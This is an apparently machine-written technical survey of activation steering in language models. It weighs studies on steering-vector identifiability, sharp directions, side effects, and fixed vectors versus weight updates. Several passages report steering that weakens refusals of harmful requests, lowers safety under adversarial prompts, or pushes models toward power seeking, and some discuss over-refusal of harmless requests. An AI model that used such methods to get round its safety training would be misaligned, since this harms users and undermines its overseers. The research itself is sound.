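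If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output to first order. Suppose activations consist of three numbers and the model's output depends only on the first two. Adding (2, 1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (2, 1, 5), or (2, 1, c) for any c. The concept's direction is called "non-identifiable" because no test of the outputs can distinguish among these vectors.

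The algebra is correct, but J differs from one input to the next. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if v₀ satisfies the condition on every input, and how many such directions a language model has must be determined empirically. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B depend on only about 60 of its 4,096 dimensions. However, they based this estimate on how activations vary across 200 prompts and did not measure J. If each prompt contributes one activation, their method can find at most 199 dimensions, however many actually affect the outputs.

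Their main experiment covered five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a CAA vector from 50 pairs, then made a second version by adding a random vector at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers rated how strongly the trait appeared in answers to 100 prompts under each version. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Chance alone would give about 0.11 with two independent sets of 100 answers, so the random additions had no visible effect.

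This result means little unless the original vector changed the text substantially. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that it reliably did so, but they give no effect size comparing steered with unsteered answers. If steering moved a trait only slightly, two steered versions would look alike regardless of the vectors' directions. Another of their tests suggests that this may have happened. They compared the difference-in-means vector with one from principal components and found that the two had similar effects on sentiment in Llama (d = 0.19), even though their cosine similarity was −0.54. Two vectors that point in largely opposite directions would be unlikely to give the same result if both were steering strongly.

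The added vectors must also be long enough to matter, and in the main experiment they all had a length of 1, regardless of the length of v. A separate test used added vectors as long as v and measured how far the logits moved. The table compares the shift in the logits from steering with the further shift from the added vector.

| Trait | Qwen, steering | Qwen, addition | Llama, steering | Llama, addition |
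|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

Adding an arbitrary vector moved the logits about as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath read the test differently, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits even more. The addition shifted them only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as the replacement did. But replacing v with a vector of equal length at right angles to it moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that vector does. Distance alone would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and all five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios are lower, as expected if v moves its logits more than a random vector of equal length does.

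Equivalence also failed for some of the text ratings. When the researchers tested different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on such abstract traits, but higher variance would normally make d smaller because it increases the standard deviation.

The theoretical warning that successful steering does not identify a unique direction for a concept still holds. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe this as a limit on interpreting vectors and accept that a non-unique vector can steer well. The results from the seven types of prompt are better evidence that very different vectors can have similar average effects. Even those vectors were not strictly equivalent, since they acted differently on individual questions.

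### Sharp directions

Any part of the vector that the model ignores is harmless, but even a small part could spoil the steering if the outputs are extremely sensitive to it. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for such sensitive parts in CAA vectors.

They choose a target token that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define a loss:

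L(v) = average over prompts of −log P(target token | prompt, steering by v)

The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. If g is the gradient, changing v by a small vector u changes the loss by about

g·u + ½ uᵀHu.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λ. A step of length t along one of them contributes ½λt² to the second term. The loss is very sensitive to small steps along directions with large λ, which Azizi and colleagues call sharp. The directions with the least curvature are flat.

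Suppose v = (10, 2), with a curvature of 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. The second component makes up less than 4% of the squared length (4 of 104), but it contributes ½·100·2² = 200 to the curvature term, while the first contributes ½·1·10² = 50. Setting the second component to zero removes 80% of the curvature term, even though the resulting vector, (10, 0), still has a cosine of 0.98 with v.

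Removing the sharp directions from a real steering vector has the same effect. Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts, projected the CAA vector onto them and subtracted the result. This took under two minutes per layer. They tested it on three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and four behaviors (sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal), at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. The part they removed typically made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length.

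They report that steering along the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions. Two choices in the test weaken this result. They scaled the sharp part up to the length of the full vector, which made it several times larger than it is in practice. They also counted an input as reversed whenever the target token was less probable than an opposing token after steering, without checking whether it was already less probable before. By this standard the sharp part reversed 53% to 100% of inputs, but random directions reversed 60% to 86% in most conditions. In 19 of the 36 conditions, the rate for the sharp part was no higher than the top of that random range. The clearest exception was refusal in Llama, where the sharp part reversed 100% of inputs at every layer.

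The tests on written answers are more convincing because they compare the original and cleaned vectors at nearly the same vector length. The cleaned vector did better in all 25 conditions, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models refused when the vector was meant to increase refusals. A keyword search counted the refusals for Qwen and Llama. It missed many of Mistral's, so the Mistral figures come from a language-model judge and cover one layer.

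| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA without the sharp part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 68% | 88% |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the refusal vectors CAA found in Qwen and Llama were inverted. Their other results for Qwen suggest instead that the steering strength in the refusal test, an alpha of 5, was too high. At the same layer, adding the vector with an alpha of 1 raised refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 16%, and subtracting it with an alpha of 3 cut refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 24%, so the vector had the intended effect at moderate strengths. At an alpha of 5, refusals fell below the unsteered rate both when the researchers added the vector (44%) and when they subtracted it (68%), which would be expected if steering this strong disrupts the answers in either direction.

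Sharp removal evidently lets a vector work at higher steering strengths, which is useful, but its advantage over a CAA vector with a well-tuned alpha would probably be smaller. In another comparison, plain CAA already worked well, and removal raised its refusal rate from 92% to 100% on Qwen and from 86% to 94% on Llama. The baseline vectors also came from only 20 pairs, so some of what the method removes may be noise that a larger dataset would have averaged away.

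The gains on sycophancy were small. Steering intended to make the models correct misconceptions more often made them less honest, and sharp removal only made this effect smaller. In a rerun with 200 answers per condition, the improvement over CAA ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sharp directions also seem unlikely to explain anti-steering on multiple-choice questions. Azizi and colleagues note that removing them barely changes the probabilities of the first generated token, which are what Tan and Braun measured. The benefit appears over longer answers. On Llama, with an alpha of 3, removal cut the gap between the steered and unsteered predictions for later tokens to between a third and a quarter of its size under CAA.

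### Why a random addition does so little

Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a random vector left the text unchanged. Azizi and colleagues changed the text a great deal by removing a few percent of a vector. These results are compatible because a random vector has very little of its length in the sharp directions.

On average, a random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the share that falls in a 15-dimensional sharp subspace is

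15 / 4,096 ≈ 0.4%.

A CAA vector has 1% to 5% of its squared length in the sharp directions, 3 to 14 times the share for a random addition. It is also longer. If its length is 10, its sharp part has a length of 1 to 2.2, compared with about 0.06 for a random addition of length 1. The curvature term grows with the square of the step, so the sharp part of the CAA vector has an effect roughly 270 to 1,400 times as large.

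Adding short random vectors therefore reveals little about the errors in a real steering vector, which are not random. They come from whatever else differs between the positive and negative examples, and later layers may respond strongly to some of those differences. Azizi and colleagues suggest that wording and answer format cause the errors, though they did not test this directly.

A useful vector can only be so flat, because a direction with Jv = 0 is safe but does nothing to first order. This may be why Azizi and colleagues recommend removing the sharpest part of the vector for written answers instead of keeping only the flattest part, which they found discards too much of the signal. Removing too many directions can also hurt. For sycophancy in Llama, removing 5 worked better than removing 25.

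### Stated and actual risk-taking

A precise vector can also capture the wrong thing. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of computing a risk-taking vector in four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while the model answered two questionnaires about its attitude to risk and while it performed two risk-taking tasks. As a control, they repeated the tests with random directions.

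The source of the examples determined what the vector changed. Vectors built from descriptions of personality traits had a larger effect than the random directions in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 task tests, so steering a model to describe itself as cautious would not have made it act cautiously. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the tasks clearly changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but left the questionnaire answers within the range of the random directions.

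Only vectors from instructions about the specific task affected both, and only weakly. Much of that effect came from wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions associated with particular words, mostly words about quantity, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices.

The two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles, so the researchers could separately control what the model reported and what it did. Adding one vector of each kind moved the model's reports and behavior in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, the model reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 77% of cases.

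This matters for CAA because its usual datasets resemble questionnaires more than tasks. Their questions are about which answer a model would choose or what it believes about itself. The same split may partly explain why Raj's refusal and hallucination vectors controlled written answers poorly, although the risk-taking study did not test those behaviours.

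## What else does a steering vector change?

A steering vector usually changes more than its target behaviour. These side effects limit the strength of steering, because a user has to stop raising alpha once the answers become useless, even if the target behaviour is still weak. The directions of different concepts overlap, which is the usual explanation for the side effects, but the overlap predicts only a small part of those that researchers have measured. Fine-tuning also has side effects, though few studies have put both methods through the same tests.

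### Overlapping directions

Let v be the steering vector and u the direction of some other concept, both of length 1. The amount of u in an activation h is the dot product u·h. After steering it becomes

u·(h + alpha·v) = u·h + alpha·(u·v).

If the steering vector v and another concept's direction u both have length 1, u·v is the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3 and a strength of 10, steering moves the activation by 10 along v and by 3 along u. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the same steering would move the activation by about 0.16 along a random concept's direction.

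Subtracting 0.3u from v would remove the overlap and only slightly weaken the steering, since the activation would still move by 10·(1 − 0.3²) = 9.1 along v. But the personality-trait vectors kept interfering even after this kind of adjustment.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap explanation on 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, ranging from coding questions to complaints by angry customers. A language model then rated every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

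On average, each vector had a statistically significant effect on 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007.

Overlap between steering vectors explains only part of their side effects. Overlap is symmetric, since u·v equals v·u, so if steering towards thoroughness raises another behaviour, steering towards that behaviour should raise thoroughness. But in 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions of this measure explained 23%. Raj also found that the geometry of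 CAA vectors only modestly predicts their effects on other behaviours.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers more elaborate or more terse and many ratings changed together. The judge's habits don't seem to be the cause, because the strongest pattern in its ratings of unsteered answers explained at most 10% of the variation.

Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how later layers transform the steering vector. Using only unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W to predict activations four or five layers later, and trained a linear probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. Their forecast replaces u·v with r·(Wv), whose sign can change when the steered and measured behaviours are swapped. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast had the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with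 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39. The study didn't test fine-tuning, which could also make answers more elaborate or more terse.

### What steering preserves and what it breaks

A developer usually cares about some side effects more than others. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes only its target, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

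- **General specificity:** the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviours stay as they were.
- **Robust specificity:** those related behaviours also hold up on unusual inputs, including adversarial ones.

Goyal and Daumé tested steering on over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones. They tried five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results before and after steering with a difference in means. Its last two columns give the share of harmful requests that received a safe response.

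| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe responses, plain requests | Safe responses, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering mostly preserved general specificity. The only statistically significant loss came from a supervised steering vector, which cut Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. The 7-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B in the table was not significant, so the test may have missed moderate damage. Control specificity also mostly held, with a few losses of 7 to 10 points. Every method reduced robust specificity, making every model 5 to 30 points less safe under adversarial prompts.

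The tuning partly explains this contrast. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength and position that made the model answer many harmless requests and few harmful ones. Their search ruled out settings that stopped the model from refusing ordinary harmful requests, but it included no adversarial prompts.

One of the five methods takes the direction for over-refusal and removes the part it shares with the direction for genuine refusals, but safety under adversarial prompts still fell by 9 to 25 points. Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial wording moves the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also affects harmful requests worded this way.

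They did not run the same tests on a fine-tuned model. Training a model to refuse less could also make it easier to manipulate, so their results show that steering has a harmful side effect, but not that fine-tuning would do less harm.

Vectors for behaviours unrelated to refusal can also weaken a model's safety training, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Researchers disagree about whether a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts this effect. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation and warn that a small overlap is not evidence that a vector is safe.

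The result also depends on how much damage a developer will accept. Raj selected CAA settings while limiting how far scores could fall on a protected set of ability benchmarks. With a limit of 1%, of the selected settings that used any steering, only 37.5% kept both their effect and their benchmark scores on new questions. A limit of 3% raised this to 72.7%, and 5% added little more. Settings that passed could still damage abilities outside the protected set.

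### Preference and utility

Very strong steering can ruin an answer altogether, which is hard to explain by overlap with any one concept. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate this damage from the intended effect. For each prompt they take two matched answers, A₊ with the target concept and A₋ without it, and compute

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [p / (1 − p)], where p = P(A₊) + P(A₋).

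Suppose the model gives A₊ a probability of 0.03 and A₋ a probability of 0.01. The preference is log (0.03/0.01) = 1.1 and the utility is log (0.04/0.96) = −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, the preference rises to 2.2 and the utility falls to −4.6. Steering has strengthened the preference for the concept, but it has also cut the total probability of the two sensible answers from 0.04 to 0.01.

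Xu and colleagues tracked preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B as they varied alpha. Preference rose almost linearly at small alpha, then levelled off. Utility was highest near alpha = 0 and fell on both sides.

Their explanation assumes that the layers after the steered one work reliably only for activations near the activation manifold. A factor D(alpha) stands for this reliability. It is close to 1 near the manifold and falls towards 0 as steering pushes activations away from it. The model is then

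preference = (a·alpha + b)·D(alpha) + c

utility = b′·D(alpha) + c′

where a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept's direction, and the other letters are constants. Utility has no term in alpha of its own, because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is perpendicular to the direction for usefulness. Under this assumption, all the lost utility comes from leaving the manifold and none from overlap.

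Take D = 1/(1 + alpha²/25), a simple case of the formula they use, with a = 1 and b = c = 0.

| alpha | D | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

Beyond an alpha of 5, more steering weakens the preference and reduces utility further. A vector that is poorly aligned with its concept has a small a, so the preference may peak before the concept shows up in the text. This would explain why no steering strength was usable for so many AxBench concepts.

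The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases. But they have eight or nine adjustable constants, enough to fit many smooth curves, and Xu and colleagues use these fits to infer the distance from the manifold instead of measuring it. Their utility score counts only two particular answers, so it falls if steering leads the model to an equally good answer in different words.

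Reversing the vector can help show whether a side effect comes from overlap or from leaving the manifold. If overlap causes a loss, subtracting the vector should produce a gain, whereas if leaving the manifold causes it, a strong push should do harm in either direction. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed these improvements. Together with the fall in utility in both directions, this suggests that overlap matters most at low strengths and general disruption at high ones.

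### Does fine-tuning have the same side effects?

Xu and colleagues also trained a LoRA and a direct edit to one weight matrix, then multiplied each weight change by a strength factor, as steering does with a vector. The preference and utility curves had much the same shape as those for steering. The trade-off therefore also occurs with weight changes, and scaling one up far enough also ruins the text.

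In practice, though, people usually apply a LoRA at the strength they trained it at, where training has already pushed the model towards well-formed answers. A difference-in-means vector has no such default strength, and nothing in its calculation penalises bad text.

On ten AxBench concepts, the difference-in-means vector scored 1.06 out of 2 overall in Gemma, compared with 1.45 for a trained vector and 1.52 for LoRA. In Qwen, the scores were 1.00, 1.58 and 1.32, respectively. Each score is based on only 80 answers, and the LoRA changed a single matrix in one layer, so it was weaker than a typical LoRA. Even so, using a trained vector again removed most of the disadvantage relative to LoRA.

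Yang and colleagues compared side effects most directly, because they tested steering and fine-tuning on the same prompts. The table shows each method's loss of relevance or fluency divided by its gain in concept rating. It uses their results for Gemma 2 2B, in English and averaged over the four other languages. A value of 0.5 means the method lost half a point of relevance or fluency for every point it gained in concept rating.

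| Method | Relevance, English | Relevance, other languages | Fluency, English | Fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| LoReFT | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Full SFT (13 concepts) | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Difference in means | 0.84 | 1.96 | 0.83 | 1.87 |

For the same gain in concept score, the difference in means reduced relevance three times as much as LoRA did, and fluency about 30 times as much. In the other languages, it lost nearly two points of both relevance and fluency for every point of concept score it gained. Working an unrelated concept into an answer unavoidably makes the answer somewhat less relevant, but the loss was small with prompting.

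Full supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced relevance in English more than ReFT-r1, which steers by adding a trained vector. But all the methods that change weights did far better on fluency than either vector.

### COAST

If some changes to an activation do more harm than others, a steering method could look for the least harmful change that still has the intended effect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) does this with a method called COAST.

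The method first scales the activation h to length 1. The user then picks a target direction d and the cosine that the steered activation x should have with it. Many activations satisfy this condition, just as many places on a globe share a latitude. COAST searches for the one that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. It then restores the original length.

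The matrix Σ penalizes a change more heavily in directions where activations are usually large. Suppose the average squared activation is 100 along one axis and 1 along another. A change of (0.1, 0.5) gets a penalty of 100·0.01 + 1·0.25 = 1.25, while the equally long change (0.5, 0.1) gets 25.01. Nguyen and colleagues reason that directions with large activations carry the features a model uses most, so disturbing them should do the most damage.

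They tested COAST on making four models comply with harmful requests, and measured the models' abilities with 100-question versions of six benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with ordinary vector addition. But ordinary addition also changes the activation's length, which COAST preserves. A method called Slerp isolates this factor by rotating the activation straight towards d while keeping its length. COAST reduces to Slerp if it weights all directions equally. The table averages over a range of steering strengths.

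| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

COAST and Slerp are almost indistinguishable, so nearly all of the improvement over vector addition seems to come from preserving the length. Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage measure correlates strongly with lost accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B (r below −0.9). This correlation is weak support for the weighting, because both the measure and the accuracy loss grow with steering strength.

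COAST's weighting is also hard to reconcile with the manifold explanation. It moves the change into directions where ordinary activations are small, so a change of the same size takes an activation further outside its usual range. If leaving the manifold causes most of the harm, COAST may be protecting the wrong directions. The experiments did not include fine-tuning.

### SKOP

Steering can also make a model overlook part of its prompt. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power seeking and gave it maths problems. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost 15 dollars, but the steered model replied that the cost was missing.

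They trace such errors to attention. An attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can draw on. The score of a token is q·k/√n, where n is the length of these vectors, and a softmax function converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Luo and colleagues study steering that adds alpha·r to the query, where r is a difference in means computed from queries. This changes the gap between the scores of tokens a and b by

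alpha·r·(k_a − k_b)/√n.

Suppose the price in the pizza problem has an attention score of 3 and 20 less important tokens each have a score of 0. The price gets e³/(e³ + 20), or 50% of the attention. If steering narrows the gap from 3 to 2, the price's share falls to 27%.

Attention is normally concentrated on few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Preventing every change in attention would protect these tokens, but it would also cancel the steering, since a change to the query can only act through attention. The proposed method, SKOP, blocks just the changes that take attention away from important tokens:

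1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and find the tokens that receive 80% of the attention in each head.
2. Subtract the keys of the other tokens from the keys of these tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb attention most.

The table compares SKOP with ordinary query steering. A language model rated the first two behaviours from 1 to 4. The other rows are percentages. The last four rows measure general abilities, averaged over the steering tasks.

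| Test | No steering | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's abilities. Fine-tuning with LoRA also caused large losses on the same four ability tests, so such losses are not unique to steering. In a separate test on 100 maths problems, ordinary steering made the model wrongly claim in 11% of its answers that information was missing, and SKOP reduced this to 1%.

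The comparison probably exaggerates the damage from ordinary steering, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that changed the target behaviour most and kept it for the ability tests. A careful user would accept a weaker effect to keep the model useful. However, SKOP also preserved abilities better across a range of strengths, and its advantage extended to long prompts. When retrieving a fact from a 16,000-token text, the model was 98% accurate without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with SKOP.

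SKOP does not apply directly to CAA, because adding a vector to the residual stream changes the keys and the inputs of the multilayer perceptrons as well as the queries. Nobody has shown how much of CAA's damage comes from misplaced attention.

### Persona vectors

The side effects of steering may also depend on when it happens. In a 2025 study of persona vectors, Chen and colleagues used differences in means to compute vectors for character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They then fine-tuned models on data that strengthened these traits and used the vectors to counteract the change. Subtracting a vector while the fine-tuned model was running weakened the trait but also lowered the MMLU score.

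Adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, and leaving it out afterwards, worked better. This limited the growth of the trait with little loss on MMLU. The vector already supplies the trait during training, so gradient descent changes the weights less to produce it.

The study also found that fine-tuning has serious side effects. Some models were trained only on flawed answers in a narrow subject such as maths, yet they became more sycophantic or more inclined to make things up. MMLU would not detect this kind of change, so a comparison of side effects needs to measure character traits as well as knowledge in both fine-tuned and steered models.

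## Can a fixed vector do what a weight update does?

A fixed vector can replace a weight update if the update would move the activations by roughly the same amount on every input. If different inputs need different changes, no fixed vector will do. Most comparisons can't separate these two cases, because a difference-in-means vector and a LoRA differ in three ways at once:

- **Site:** whether the change is in the weights or in the activations.
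- **Form:** whether it is a constant or depends on the input.
- **Fitting:** whether the developer finds it by averaging activations or by gradient descent.

Some methods combine features of fixed vectors and weight updates. BitFit, a fine-tuning method from 2022, trains only the biases, so its weight update only adds constants. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses a steering vector to find the attention heads and neurons that align with a behaviour, then gives each its own rank-1 weight edit.

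| Method | Site | Form | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Activations | Constant | Averaging |
| Trained steering vector | Activations | Constant | Gradient descent |
| BitFit | Weights | Constant | Gradient descent |
| LoReFT | Activations | Input-dependent | Gradient descent |
| LoRA | Weights | Input-dependent | Gradient descent |
| *Steer2Edit* | Weights | Input-dependent | Calculated from a steering vector |

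In this table, CAA has nothing in common with either LoRA or the method of *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. The AxBench scores already suggested that the site of the edit matters least, since LoReFT edits activations and still beat LoRA.

### What a constant cannot do

Suppose an activation is a single number, +1 on one input and −1 on another, and the model would behave correctly if these became +2 and −2. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same constant c to both, but c would have to be 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. The best compromise is c = 0, which means no steering. Doubling the activation gives the correct value on both inputs, and a change to a weight matrix can do that.

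Now suppose the inputs +1 and −1 have targets +2 and 0. Adding 1 works for both, but no single multiplier does, because the first input needs a factor of 2 and the second a factor of 0. Adding a constant can therefore make some edits that multiplying by a matrix cannot. LoReFT can handle both cases because its edit includes a matrix and a constant.

The same reasoning gives a way to measure how far a fine-tuned model behaves like a steered one. For each input, let D be the fine-tuned activation minus the original activation at some layer. The best constant is the average of D, by the same argument that Im and Li used for matched pairs, and the share of the change it captures is

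‖average of D‖² / average of ‖D‖².

If fine-tuning shifts one input's activation by (2, 1) and another's by (2, −1), the average shift is (2, 0) and the share is 4/5. In the doubling example, the share is zero. A share near 1 would mean that fine-tuning had in effect added a steering vector at that layer. Like Im and Li's theorem, the measure concerns distances between activations, and a small remaining difference could still affect the generated text.

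### Comparing the two changes step by step

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out which activation changes can stand in for a weight change. They start with the gated multilayer perceptron (MLP) that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. It computes

MLP(h) = W_d·m, where m = φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and φ is a nonlinear function. The first factor acts as a gate, scaling each entry of W_u·h. W_d then maps the result, m, to the output.

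Steering just before the MLP replaces h with h + Δh. For a small Δh, the output changes by about

W_d·[G ⊙ (W_g·Δh) + φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·Δh)],

where G = φ′(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h). Fine-tuning instead changes the three matrices by small amounts ΔW_d, ΔW_g and ΔW_u, and the output changes by about

(ΔW_d)·m + W_d·[G ⊙ (ΔW_g·h) + φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (ΔW_u·h)].

The brackets have the same structure, and Adila and colleagues describe the term (ΔW_d)·m as the only difference. Any effect of steering before the MLP has to pass through W_d. If W_d can't produce output in some direction, no Δh can change that, but an update to W_d can. Steering after the MLP avoids this restriction because it adds to the output directly.

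For a fixed vector, the contents of the brackets matter just as much. Fine-tuning has ΔW_g·h where steering has W_g·Δh, and ΔW_g·h changes with the input. A one-number MLP makes this concrete. Let φ(z) = z and set all three weights to 1, so that MLP(h) = h². Raising W_u to 1.1 changes the output to 1.1h². Shifting the input gives

(h + Δh)² ≈ h² + 2h·Δh,

which equals 1.1h² if Δh = 0.05h. The required shift is +0.05 at h = 1 and −0.05 at h = −1, so the best constant is again zero. The equivalence holds between a weight update and a shift that varies with the input, not between a weight update and a steering vector.

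The approximation also holds only for small changes, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, it gives an output change of 2 for a shift of 1 at h = 1, but the actual change is 3. Steering often adds a vector whose length is a sizeable fraction of the activation's, and the approximation may fail for shifts that large.

### Why steer after the whole block?

If s is the residual stream after attention, the whole block produces

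y = s + MLP(s).

An experimenter could edit the MLP's output before the addition, or edit y after it. Adila and colleagues recommend the second site because an edit there can depend on everything in the stream, including what attention has just added. In the extreme case where W_d = 0, the MLP outputs zero for every input, so an edit that depends only on this output is constant, while an edit after the block can still vary with s.

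They support this with a measurement on a Llama 3.2 model. Across its layers, the MLP's output was 40% to 70% as long as the block's output. They treat this ratio as a ceiling on how much of fine-tuning's effect an edit to the MLP's output could reproduce. The argument is loose because the length of ordinary outputs doesn't show where fine-tuning makes its changes.

The later site can also lose something. An edit after the block sees only the sum of s and MLP(s), so it may be unable to react to the MLP's part alone. Adila and colleagues prove that the best linear edit after the block imitates a given linear edit after the MLP with a relative error of

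w₁·sin²θ₁ + w₂·sin²θ₂ + …

Each weight w is the share of the edit's squared size that one of its separate components carries, so the weights add up to 1. Each angle θ measures how differently the two sites arrange the same set of inputs. With two equally large components at angles of 0 and 30 degrees, the error is 0.5·0 + 0.5·0.25, or 12.5%. The error is small when inputs that are similar at one site are also similar at the other.

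None of this helps an ordinary steering vector. Adding a constant c to the MLP's output gives the same result as adding it after the block, s + MLP(s) + c. The choice between these two sites matters only for an edit that depends on the activation.

### How close does the adapter come to fine-tuning?

Adila and colleagues' own method adds a small trained network, called an adapter, after every block:

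h → h + W₂·φ(W₁·h).

W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices like LoRA's A and B. In the main experiments φ is the identity, so the edit is a rank-r matrix multiplied by h, with no constant term.

The adapter was trained on six tasks: yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), sentence puzzles (Winogrande), science questions (ARC), two kinds of maths problem (GSM8K and AQuA) and nested list operations (ListOps). Another version was trained with one constant vector per layer. The table shows the difference in average accuracy between each method and full SFT, in percentage points, over five runs.

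| Method | Parameters trained | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.41–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
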